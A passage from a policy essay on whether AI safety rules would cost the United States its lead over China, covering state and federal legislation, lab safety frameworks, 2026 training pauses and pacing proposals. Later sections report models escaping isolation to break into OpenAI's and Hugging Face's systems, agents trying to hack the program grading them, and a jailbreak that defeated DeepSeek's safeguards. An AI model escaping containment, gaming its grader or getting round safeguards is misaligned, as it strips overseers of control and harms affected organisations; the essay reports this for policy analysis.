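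The weakest assumption for American policy may be that the main rival is foreign. Abraham and colleagues treat each country as a single player that directs its companies, and Roussel and colleagues admit that this leaves out competition within each country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are often closer to one another in capability than any of them is to a Chinese developer. In the two-team model, a lead of 0.4 over a foreign rival with enmity of 0.8 would allow a safety level of 0.5, while a lead of 0.05 over a domestic rival with enmity of 0.2 would allow 0.25. The company would have to cut its safety to the lower level to stay ahead of the domestic rival, even though it would much rather lose to that rival than to the foreign one.

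Lengthening the lead over China wouldn't help this company, because the domestic rival would still be just behind. A rule that held both American companies to the same standard could help, since neither would gain on the other by skimping on safety. They could then raise their safety from 0.25 to 0.5 before the foreign rival had a reason to overtake them.

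## The claim that safety rules would hand China the lead

A shared safety standard would help American developers in the two-team model, but only if it didn't slow them enough for a Chinese rival to overtake them. Many American politicians and companies say safety rules would slow developers that much. Transformer quotes an essay opposing such rules in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) sets out the usual argument that the cost of complying with rules slows innovation, which leaves a country poorer and militarily weaker.

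Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he describes it as a bet that a country can win first and deal with the risks later. The bet depends on three premises:

1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
3. Being first adds more to a country's security than fast, lightly governed AI takes away.

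Abiri rejects all of them. His opponents have better replies on some than on others, and the answer depends a good deal on the rule in question.

### Where politicians have used the claim

In 2024, California nearly passed the first American law on catastrophic AI risk. The bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI objected that the bill could drive engineers out of California, and that protecting America's edge in AI was a job for the federal government. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that leaving wouldn't help, because it applied to any company doing business in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for a different reason, which was that he thought it singled out expensive models and would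 miss smaller ones in risky settings.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance made the argument at a summit in Paris, warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also told European governments not to work with authoritarian regimes on AI. Europe was already worried about its own competitiveness, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposed delay had little to do with frontier safety, because it left in place the duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

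The boldest American attempt to remove safety rules was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. A lobbyist quoted in Lawfare said that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Republicans tried again that November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) describes criticism from both parties and some governors, and Congress again failed to act.

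Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register, declares that the United States is in a race for supremacy and that its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every such move since, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

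By June 2026 the White House was offering to support federal online safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. The same month, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

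Their draft would have replaced state laws with federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, and given CAISI $100 million a year to run the system. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced state laws with essentially nothing. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet, but thought it overrode too many state laws to be worth passing as written.

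In July Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), it would stop states from placing new duties on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier models. ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the state rules would lose force immediately, while the federal auditing market would take years to build. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive.

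The claim has been more successful at delaying federal rules than at abolishing state ones. It has also changed, and someone who supports the FRONTIER Act can believe that America could have safety rules without losing its lead to China, provided that each state doesn't write its own.

### Whether extra speed produces a lasting lead

Abiri disputes the first premise because AI spreads quickly. Developers openly released about two-thirds of the foundation models of 2023. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later, so a rival that waited could get the same ability for about a tenth of the price. He concludes that governments are accepting permanent risks for temporary benefits.

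His opponents can reply that America doesn't need a permanent lead. If recursive self-improvement begins soon, being a few months ahead at the right moment could be enough. America's advantage in compute has also lasted better than its advantage on benchmarks. This is a good reply for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, but it makes the argument for deregulation depend on a forecast that many supporters of deregulation, including Sriram Krishnan, reject.

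The claim also got a rough test in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks wrote a week later that the order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". If it had slowed them much, the American lead should have grown after Trump revoked it. Measurements up to July 2026 show no clear growth. But Biden's order mainly required developers to report on large training runs and safety tests, so there wasn't much of a burden to remove. Distillation may also have hidden any gain.

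Distillation also weakens the assumption that every month of American delay gains China a month. If half of Chinese progress came from copying American models, a one-month American delay would delay that half too, and the lead would shrink by only about two weeks. The actual share is unknown but probably above zero.

### What the rules cost

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governor Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and describe each new model when they release it, but they don't need permission to release it. New York and Illinois have nearly the same transparency rules, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

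A company can comply with these laws without doing much. Bullock cites xAI, which published a brief, general plan that California has no realistic way to make the company improve. Such easy compliance is strong evidence against the claim that these laws slow American developers, but it also means the laws may not make anyone much safer.

The most detailed estimate of what such rules would cost is in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He assumes that a large company would spend $25 million on similar tests and that GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion to train. Testing would then add 0.1 per cent to the cost. People at AI companies told him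 that delay, staff and complexity would raise this to about 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

That percentage depends heavily on the cost of training. If a model cost $1 billion to train, the same $25 million would be 2.5 per cent, not counting any delay. But a developer can use many of the same tests for several models, and the large companies already do much of this testing voluntarily.

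Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* makes the best reply. Its author accepts most of Alexander's points but thinks Alexander leaves out the main drawback of rules, that people work more slowly when they have to consult one another. About 2.5 per cent of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, but the author thinks the department slows the business by far more than that. Rules also tend to grow, as they did for banks after 2008 and for airlines after the 11 September attacks. Both points are plausible, but the author doesn't estimate the slowdown, and he accepts that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth having.

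He adds that talented young researchers might avoid companies with a lot of compliance work. A commenter with many friends in the field disagreed, saying that most of them wanted to build AGI with some care and that many had chosen to join Anthropic.

### Small firms and fifty states

Trump's order has a stronger argument about start-ups, because the fixed costs of compliance take up a larger share of a small company's budget. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company new to such work might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality controls that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and about €71,000 a year to maintain them. The higher set-up cost is about a sixth of the annual budget of a start-up that spends €2 million a year, but only about 0.003 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends €10 billion.

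People have overstated such figures. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the same study to claim that the Act would add 17 per cent to all AI spending. The researchers replied that 17 per cent was a maximum and applied only to high-risk systems at companies with no quality controls.

Differences between state laws raise these costs. Strange Loop Canon lists laws on discrimination in Colorado, digital likenesses in Washington, training data in California and chatbots in Utah. A small company with customers in all four states has to find out which apply to its product. The White House has counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, according to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. That count overstates the problem because most bills never become law. A company can also follow the strictest state's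 rule everywhere, unless two states' rules conflict.

The argument about start-ups therefore works against some state laws, but it barely applies to the ones on catastrophic risk. Those laws cover only a handful of very large companies, and the three states' versions are almost identical, so companies don't face fifty different sets of rules.

Alexander makes a similar distinction. He thinks Colorado's 2024 law could have done real damage, because it would have required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI in important decisions to do yearly assessments and hear appeals. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries rise by using a technology widely, a law that discourages a hospital from using AI helps China more than one that makes OpenAI publish a safety plan. Colorado has since repealed the law, though a federal proposal of July 2026 still used it as an example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump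 administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Evidence from other industries

Frontier AI laws are too new for much research on their effects, so both sides use evidence from other industries. Abiri cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which companies test products under supervision, and which cut the time to get authorization by 40 per cent. The median time for an American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and set it fixed deadlines. He also argues that California's zero-emission rules helped create Tesla.

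The first two cases show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than none, and a ten-month review would use up the American lead in AI. The Tesla case is more helpful, but California asked carmakers for cleaner cars and got them. A rule requiring safer AI may well likewise produce better safety methods without making models more capable.

Other evidence supports Abiri's opponents. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen estimated that a set of French labour rules for companies with at least 50 employees reduced innovation by about 5 per cent. Abiri acknowledges that America's Dodd-Frank banking law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion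 a year and hit small banks hardest. But he also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy.

Rules can clearly slow an industry down, particularly its smaller companies. So the second premise is true of some laws, and Abiri goes too far when he calls the trade-off largely illusory. But none of these studies is about a few very rich companies that have to test and describe their best products.

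### How much of an eight-month lead a rule would use up

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, at the top of the measured range, and China's pace doesn't change. A one-off four-week test costs about one month, once. A rule that slows American progress by 5 per cent costs

0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months a year

At that rate the lead would last more than 13 years.

Tests before every release are harder to judge, because the time lost depends on what the developer does during them. If it keeps working on the next model, a month-long test makes each release a month late, but the delays don't add up. If it stops all work for each test and releases three models a year, it loses three months every year.

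| Rule | Lead after one year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| One four-week test | 7 months | 7 months |
| Four-week test before every release, work continues | 7 months | 7 months |
| Progress 5 per cent slower | 7.4 months | 6.2 months |
| Four-week halt for each of three models a year | 5 months | China ahead by 1 month |

Lawmakers can therefore do more to protect the lead by letting research continue during a test than by shortening the test a little. None of the three state laws orders research to stop. But a one-month delay would erase a quarter of a four-month lead, and a company that expects its AI to start improving itself might find even that hard to accept.

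Alexander does his own sum in compute. He assumes that America has ten times as much as China and that this is worth one to two years. If safety rules add 2 per cent to the cost of training, the advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8. Assuming that each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the share of the lead that remains is

log 9.8 / log 10 ≈ 0.991

The loss is about 0.9 per cent of one to two years, or three to six days. If rules instead added 10 per cent to the cost, the loss would be two to four weeks.

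Alexander then compares this with selling advanced chips to China, which by one estimate he uses would have cut the American advantage to about two times. On the same assumptions, those sales would have shortened the US lead by 8 to 17 months. The limits on H200 sales make the actual loss smaller, but only very heavy safety rules would match it. Alexander is right that people who oppose safety rules because of China, yet support large chip sales, have their priorities backwards. Nvidia's supporters could answer that chip sales also bring benefits, but so do safety rules, if they work.

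His figures are much less certain than they look, because the 1 per cent came from informal conversations. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for rules like California's to make much difference to the lead.

### What China requires

Chinese developers face such rules too, contrary to the assumption behind Sacks's complaint. China regulated generative AI before the United States did. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to respect "core socialist values", and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

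A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The developer also has to check samples of its training data for illegal content. Officials also test each model with questions before approving it.

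At first this caused long delays. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, waited about six months for approval in 2023. Abiri uses the case to show that China isn't a regulatory "wild west", but it also shows that reviews before release can slow a company down, which counts against his second argument. Once companies knew what to submit, most leading models got through within weeks, and regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025.

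Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and with a hidden marker in the file. Online platforms must look for these markers and warn users when they find them.

Most of these rules aim to control what people see and read. The 2024 standard briefly tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but sets no test for any of this. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government-backed standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control at more length, but companies don't have to follow it.

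China does enforce its AI rules, but enforcement focuses on the same concerns. In the first months of a campaign that began in April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included unregistered services and apps that imitate people's faces and voices.

Chinese developers have two advantages that support the claim. China's generative AI rules cover only services offered to the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without an assessment. The government also softened the rules during drafting, dropping a plan to license every service and a demand that all output be accurate. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

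California doesn't stop companies from training AI models or make them wait for approval. China regulates AI too, and a Chinese developer releasing a chatbot at home faces more checks than an American one does, although fewer of them concern catastrophic risk. An American law that required thorough tests for weapons and loss-of-control risks would go beyond anything China demands, and it is reasonable to think China wouldn't match it.

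### Whether speed makes a country safer

Abiri's third premise is the hardest to test, because it compares two risks that nobody can measure well. Suppose that another month of lead lowers the chance of a serious defeat by 0.3 percentage points. A month of testing is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an equally serious accident or attack by more than that. Abiri argues that unregulated speed makes misinformation, hacking, biological weapons and loss of control more dangerous. He may be right, but he can't show that the added danger outweighs the benefit of a longer lead in every case.

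The best evidence that being first improves security comes from hacking. When Anthropic developed its Mythos model in 2026, it gave selected organizations early access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Americans gained from having the model first, but they gained because Anthropic held back its general release. If it had used its lead only to sell the model sooner, attackers would have had it too. A law requiring tests and precautions might also have made Anthropic hold the model back.

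Some safety rules also protect the lead directly. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and Alexander notes that many of the same measures would contain a dangerous AI and keep out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would help enforce a future treaty and make smuggling harder. Strange Loop Canon replies that companies already have strong reasons to guard models worth billions, and that theft doesn't explain most of China's progress. The accusations of 2026 have weakened the second point.

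A lack of settled rules can also cause delays. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities. Bullock explains that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether, under a law written for other purposes and with no chance to contest the decision first. The administration had spent eighteen months warning that regulation would slow American AI, yet its order stopped one of the country's best models overnight. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a quick hearing, and officials would have to justify the order.

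## What competition does to developers' safety commitments

American developers wrote most of their own safety rules. State laws mostly let the largest companies decide what goes in their safety plans, so a company that sees a rival catching up can usually change its plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all allowed for this in writing. In 2026, though, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training while its rivals carried on.

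### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

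In the two-team model, a company that kept this promise would have no enmity towards a careful rival, so it would have no reason to cut corners to beat it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and nobody else can enforce the promise. By 2026 Anthropic arguably qualified. It presents itself as the cautious developer, and Amodei thought AI able to build its own successors might be a year or two away. OpenAI could answer that it was about as close to AGI as Anthropic.

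The Charter survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but the company's newer principles leave out the promise, as Euronews (2026) noticed. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This commitment is weaker because OpenAI could collaborate for a while and then resume competing, though it does cover a close race between equals, which the Charter's promise does not. Altman promises to explain changes to OpenAI's principles but doesn't explain this one.

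OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the mission in the 2018 Charter didn't contain the word either.

### Permission to match a careless rival

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a dangerous model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust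 its safety requirements*, 2025).

The clause is based on marginal risk, meaning the risk that one more model adds. Suppose a rival's unguarded model gives some group a 10 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, and an unguarded OpenAI model would raise that to 11 per cent. OpenAI's safeguards would prevent only one percentage point of risk, although they might have prevented ten if the rival had been careful. But every developer can reason the same way. If OpenAI and four more companies each added a point, the chance would reach 15 per cent, even though each company's decision seemed unimportant.

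Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted clauses of this kind too, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer and date | What the company would do | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Stop competing and assist the other project | A careful rival is close to AGI |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Possibly lower its safeguards, while pressing Washington to regulate | A rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards |
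| OpenAI, 2025 | Possibly lower its requirements, while staying more protective than the rival | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Possibly not adopt some of its recommended precautions | Other developers don't adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay development | Its leaders think that it is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |

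The change in 2026 went furthest. Anthropic had previously promised to pause training if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It replaced this with the narrower promise in the table and regular public reports on its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Asking the leader to wait makes some sense because it has the most time to spare, but a company that considers itself second has no duty to delay. If two companies each think the other is ahead, neither will delay.

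None of these triggers depends on a rival's nationality. A Chinese open-weight model could activate OpenAI's 2025 clause because users can strip out the model's safeguards, but a careless release by an American company could activate it too.

Competition can also affect safety work without any clause. OpenAI's 2025 revision relied more on automated tests so that evaluation could keep up with more frequent model updates. The revision came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

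### The incidents that made OpenAI pause

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced. The models bypassed the controls isolating them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

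On 18 August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Axios described this as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good results. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced closer monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the compute it needs.

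Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). The post was viewed more than 170 million times. The next day, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's view that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes. Altman then discussed with his staff a voluntary pause that would be coordinated with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

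OpenAI paused again on its own from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

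The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so even if all progress had stopped, they would have taken less than a month off an American lead of four to eight months. The monitoring could shorten the lead by more. On Scott Alexander's assumptions about compute, a 20 per cent overhead at every American developer would cut the country's compute advantage from 10 times to about 8.3 times and its lead by one to two months. The burden OpenAI chose could therefore be about ten times as heavy as the one Alexander expected from safety laws, though the overhead may apply to only part of OpenAI's compute.

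There are reasons not to read too much into OpenAI's August pause. Two weeks after it began, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model was the first to reach the Critical level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denies. OpenAI was also so short of compute in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so pausing some training may have been less of a sacrifice than usual. Even so, it paused without waiting for Chinese developers, Anthropic or Google to do the same.

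### What Anthropic has promised to do alone

Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made the power and risks of AI undeniable, and that serious risks from autonomous AI might soon follow. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

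In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in more revealing ways.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
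2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed on its own only to bringing in outside evaluators, which makes it easier for others to see how fast the company is moving but doesn't oblige it to slow down. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would monitor how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic expects these measurements to change if the industry coordinates. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without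 government support, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law.

By November the evaluators had started work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these rules voluntarily, and Amodei hoped to formalize them later. He still rejected a complete stop, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

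### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

The OpenAI plan starts from a measurement. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to each fragment of text that actually comes next, and there are *N* fragments,

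loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Perplexity falls as the model improves, so a limit would set a minimum score.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. They proposed that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They didn't say where the first limit should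 be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Four days later Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, which AI companies rarely do. But Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the score covers only a model's initial training on text and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of what makes them useful for science and programming. A company that had reached the limit could do more reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. For example, a developer might change its training text so that a model predicted the test passages badly but still wrote excellent code.

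Some of OpenAI's actions don't fit comfortably with the proposal. According to its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI's first goal is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. The plan keeps people involved, but an automated researcher would also make recursive self-improvement possible.

### Whether pacing mainly helps the leader

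Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he writes but puts commercial success first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. He argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise any part that gets in its way.

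Karpf's best evidence concerns the evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them inside banks and regulators can impose large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside employees who might earn five times as much, and the evaluator would eventually apply for one of their jobs. Karpf compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also quotes a writer who argues that Anthropic can take away any authority that METR, one of the evaluators, has over it.

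METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives his argument some support. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing, which a fully captured auditor would be unlikely to do. The redactions also have a safety reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would speed up the race. But a government supervisor would at least have the power to overrule the redactions.

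Amodei has answered part of this criticism by asking Congress to require evaluators. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Neither position would reduce the demands on Anthropic. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has also backed independent auditors and shared standards, and Karpf reports that Elon Musk responded favourably. Rivals would have less reason to support the plan if it helped only Anthropic, although rules can also help all large companies against newcomers.

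The design of a limit affects who gains from it. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on some measure, a rival's scores 90, and nobody may go above 105. Anthropic can then improve by only 5 points and its rival by 15, so the limit restricts the leader more. If everyone may instead improve by no more than 5 points a year, the leader keeps its place. Karpf's suspicion therefore applies more strongly to speed limits than to a fixed ceiling.

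Other critics think the plan requires too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees with much of Amodei's proposed law but not with his strategy of staying near the front so that other companies copy Anthropic's good practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects that the strategy draws others into the race to superintelligence and that the practices they copy are still inadequate. He thinks the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

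### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest case of the national security frame weakening a safety commitment is a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement ruled out similar uses.

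In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

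The government can reasonably argue that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful military operation. But it could have acted on that argument by buying from another company, and the designation went well beyond that. Any developer that keeps the ability to change, restrict or withdraw its model could face the same accusation, and nearly every safety commitment depends on that ability.

Anthropic didn't give way, and no Chinese release or commercial threat caused the dispute. But the Pentagon could more easily punish a supplier for setting limits because other American companies were willing to supply it.

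### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese developers have also made safety commitments, though with fewer conditions under which they would have to stop. In May 2024, Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. In 2025, METR found twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese.

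Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments in December 2024 through a government-backed industry association. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about them. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks. It sets red lines that a model must not cross and warning levels that come before them, but it doesn't bind the commercial developers.

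Practice has often lagged behind these promises. In September 2025 CAISI found that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI isn't neutral, and DeepSeek has since released much newer models. But a developer can't recall a model once it has released the weights, which limits what any later promise can achieve.

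Some Chinese engineers feel the same pressure as Americans. In September 2026 the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, expected AI to match his work within six months to a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his explanation for continuing anyway. He reasoned that if he slowed his company's training, other companies' models would still advance and end his career, so he had to join "the cruel arms race". He also distrusted OpenAI and especially Anthropic, and wanted the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone. This is one person's view, but it suggests how an American proposal to slow down could look like an attempt to keep control.

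### How to tell fear of China from the pursuit of profit

A company will usually want to move fast whether it fears China or wants profits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman describe competition in both commercial and national terms. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, suspected American companies of using the Chinese threat for their own ends, but also found in Altman's and Amodei's early writings a real conviction that the first to build powerful AI would take everything. Statements of motive are therefore poor evidence, and it is more useful to look for choices where the two motives would lead to different decisions.

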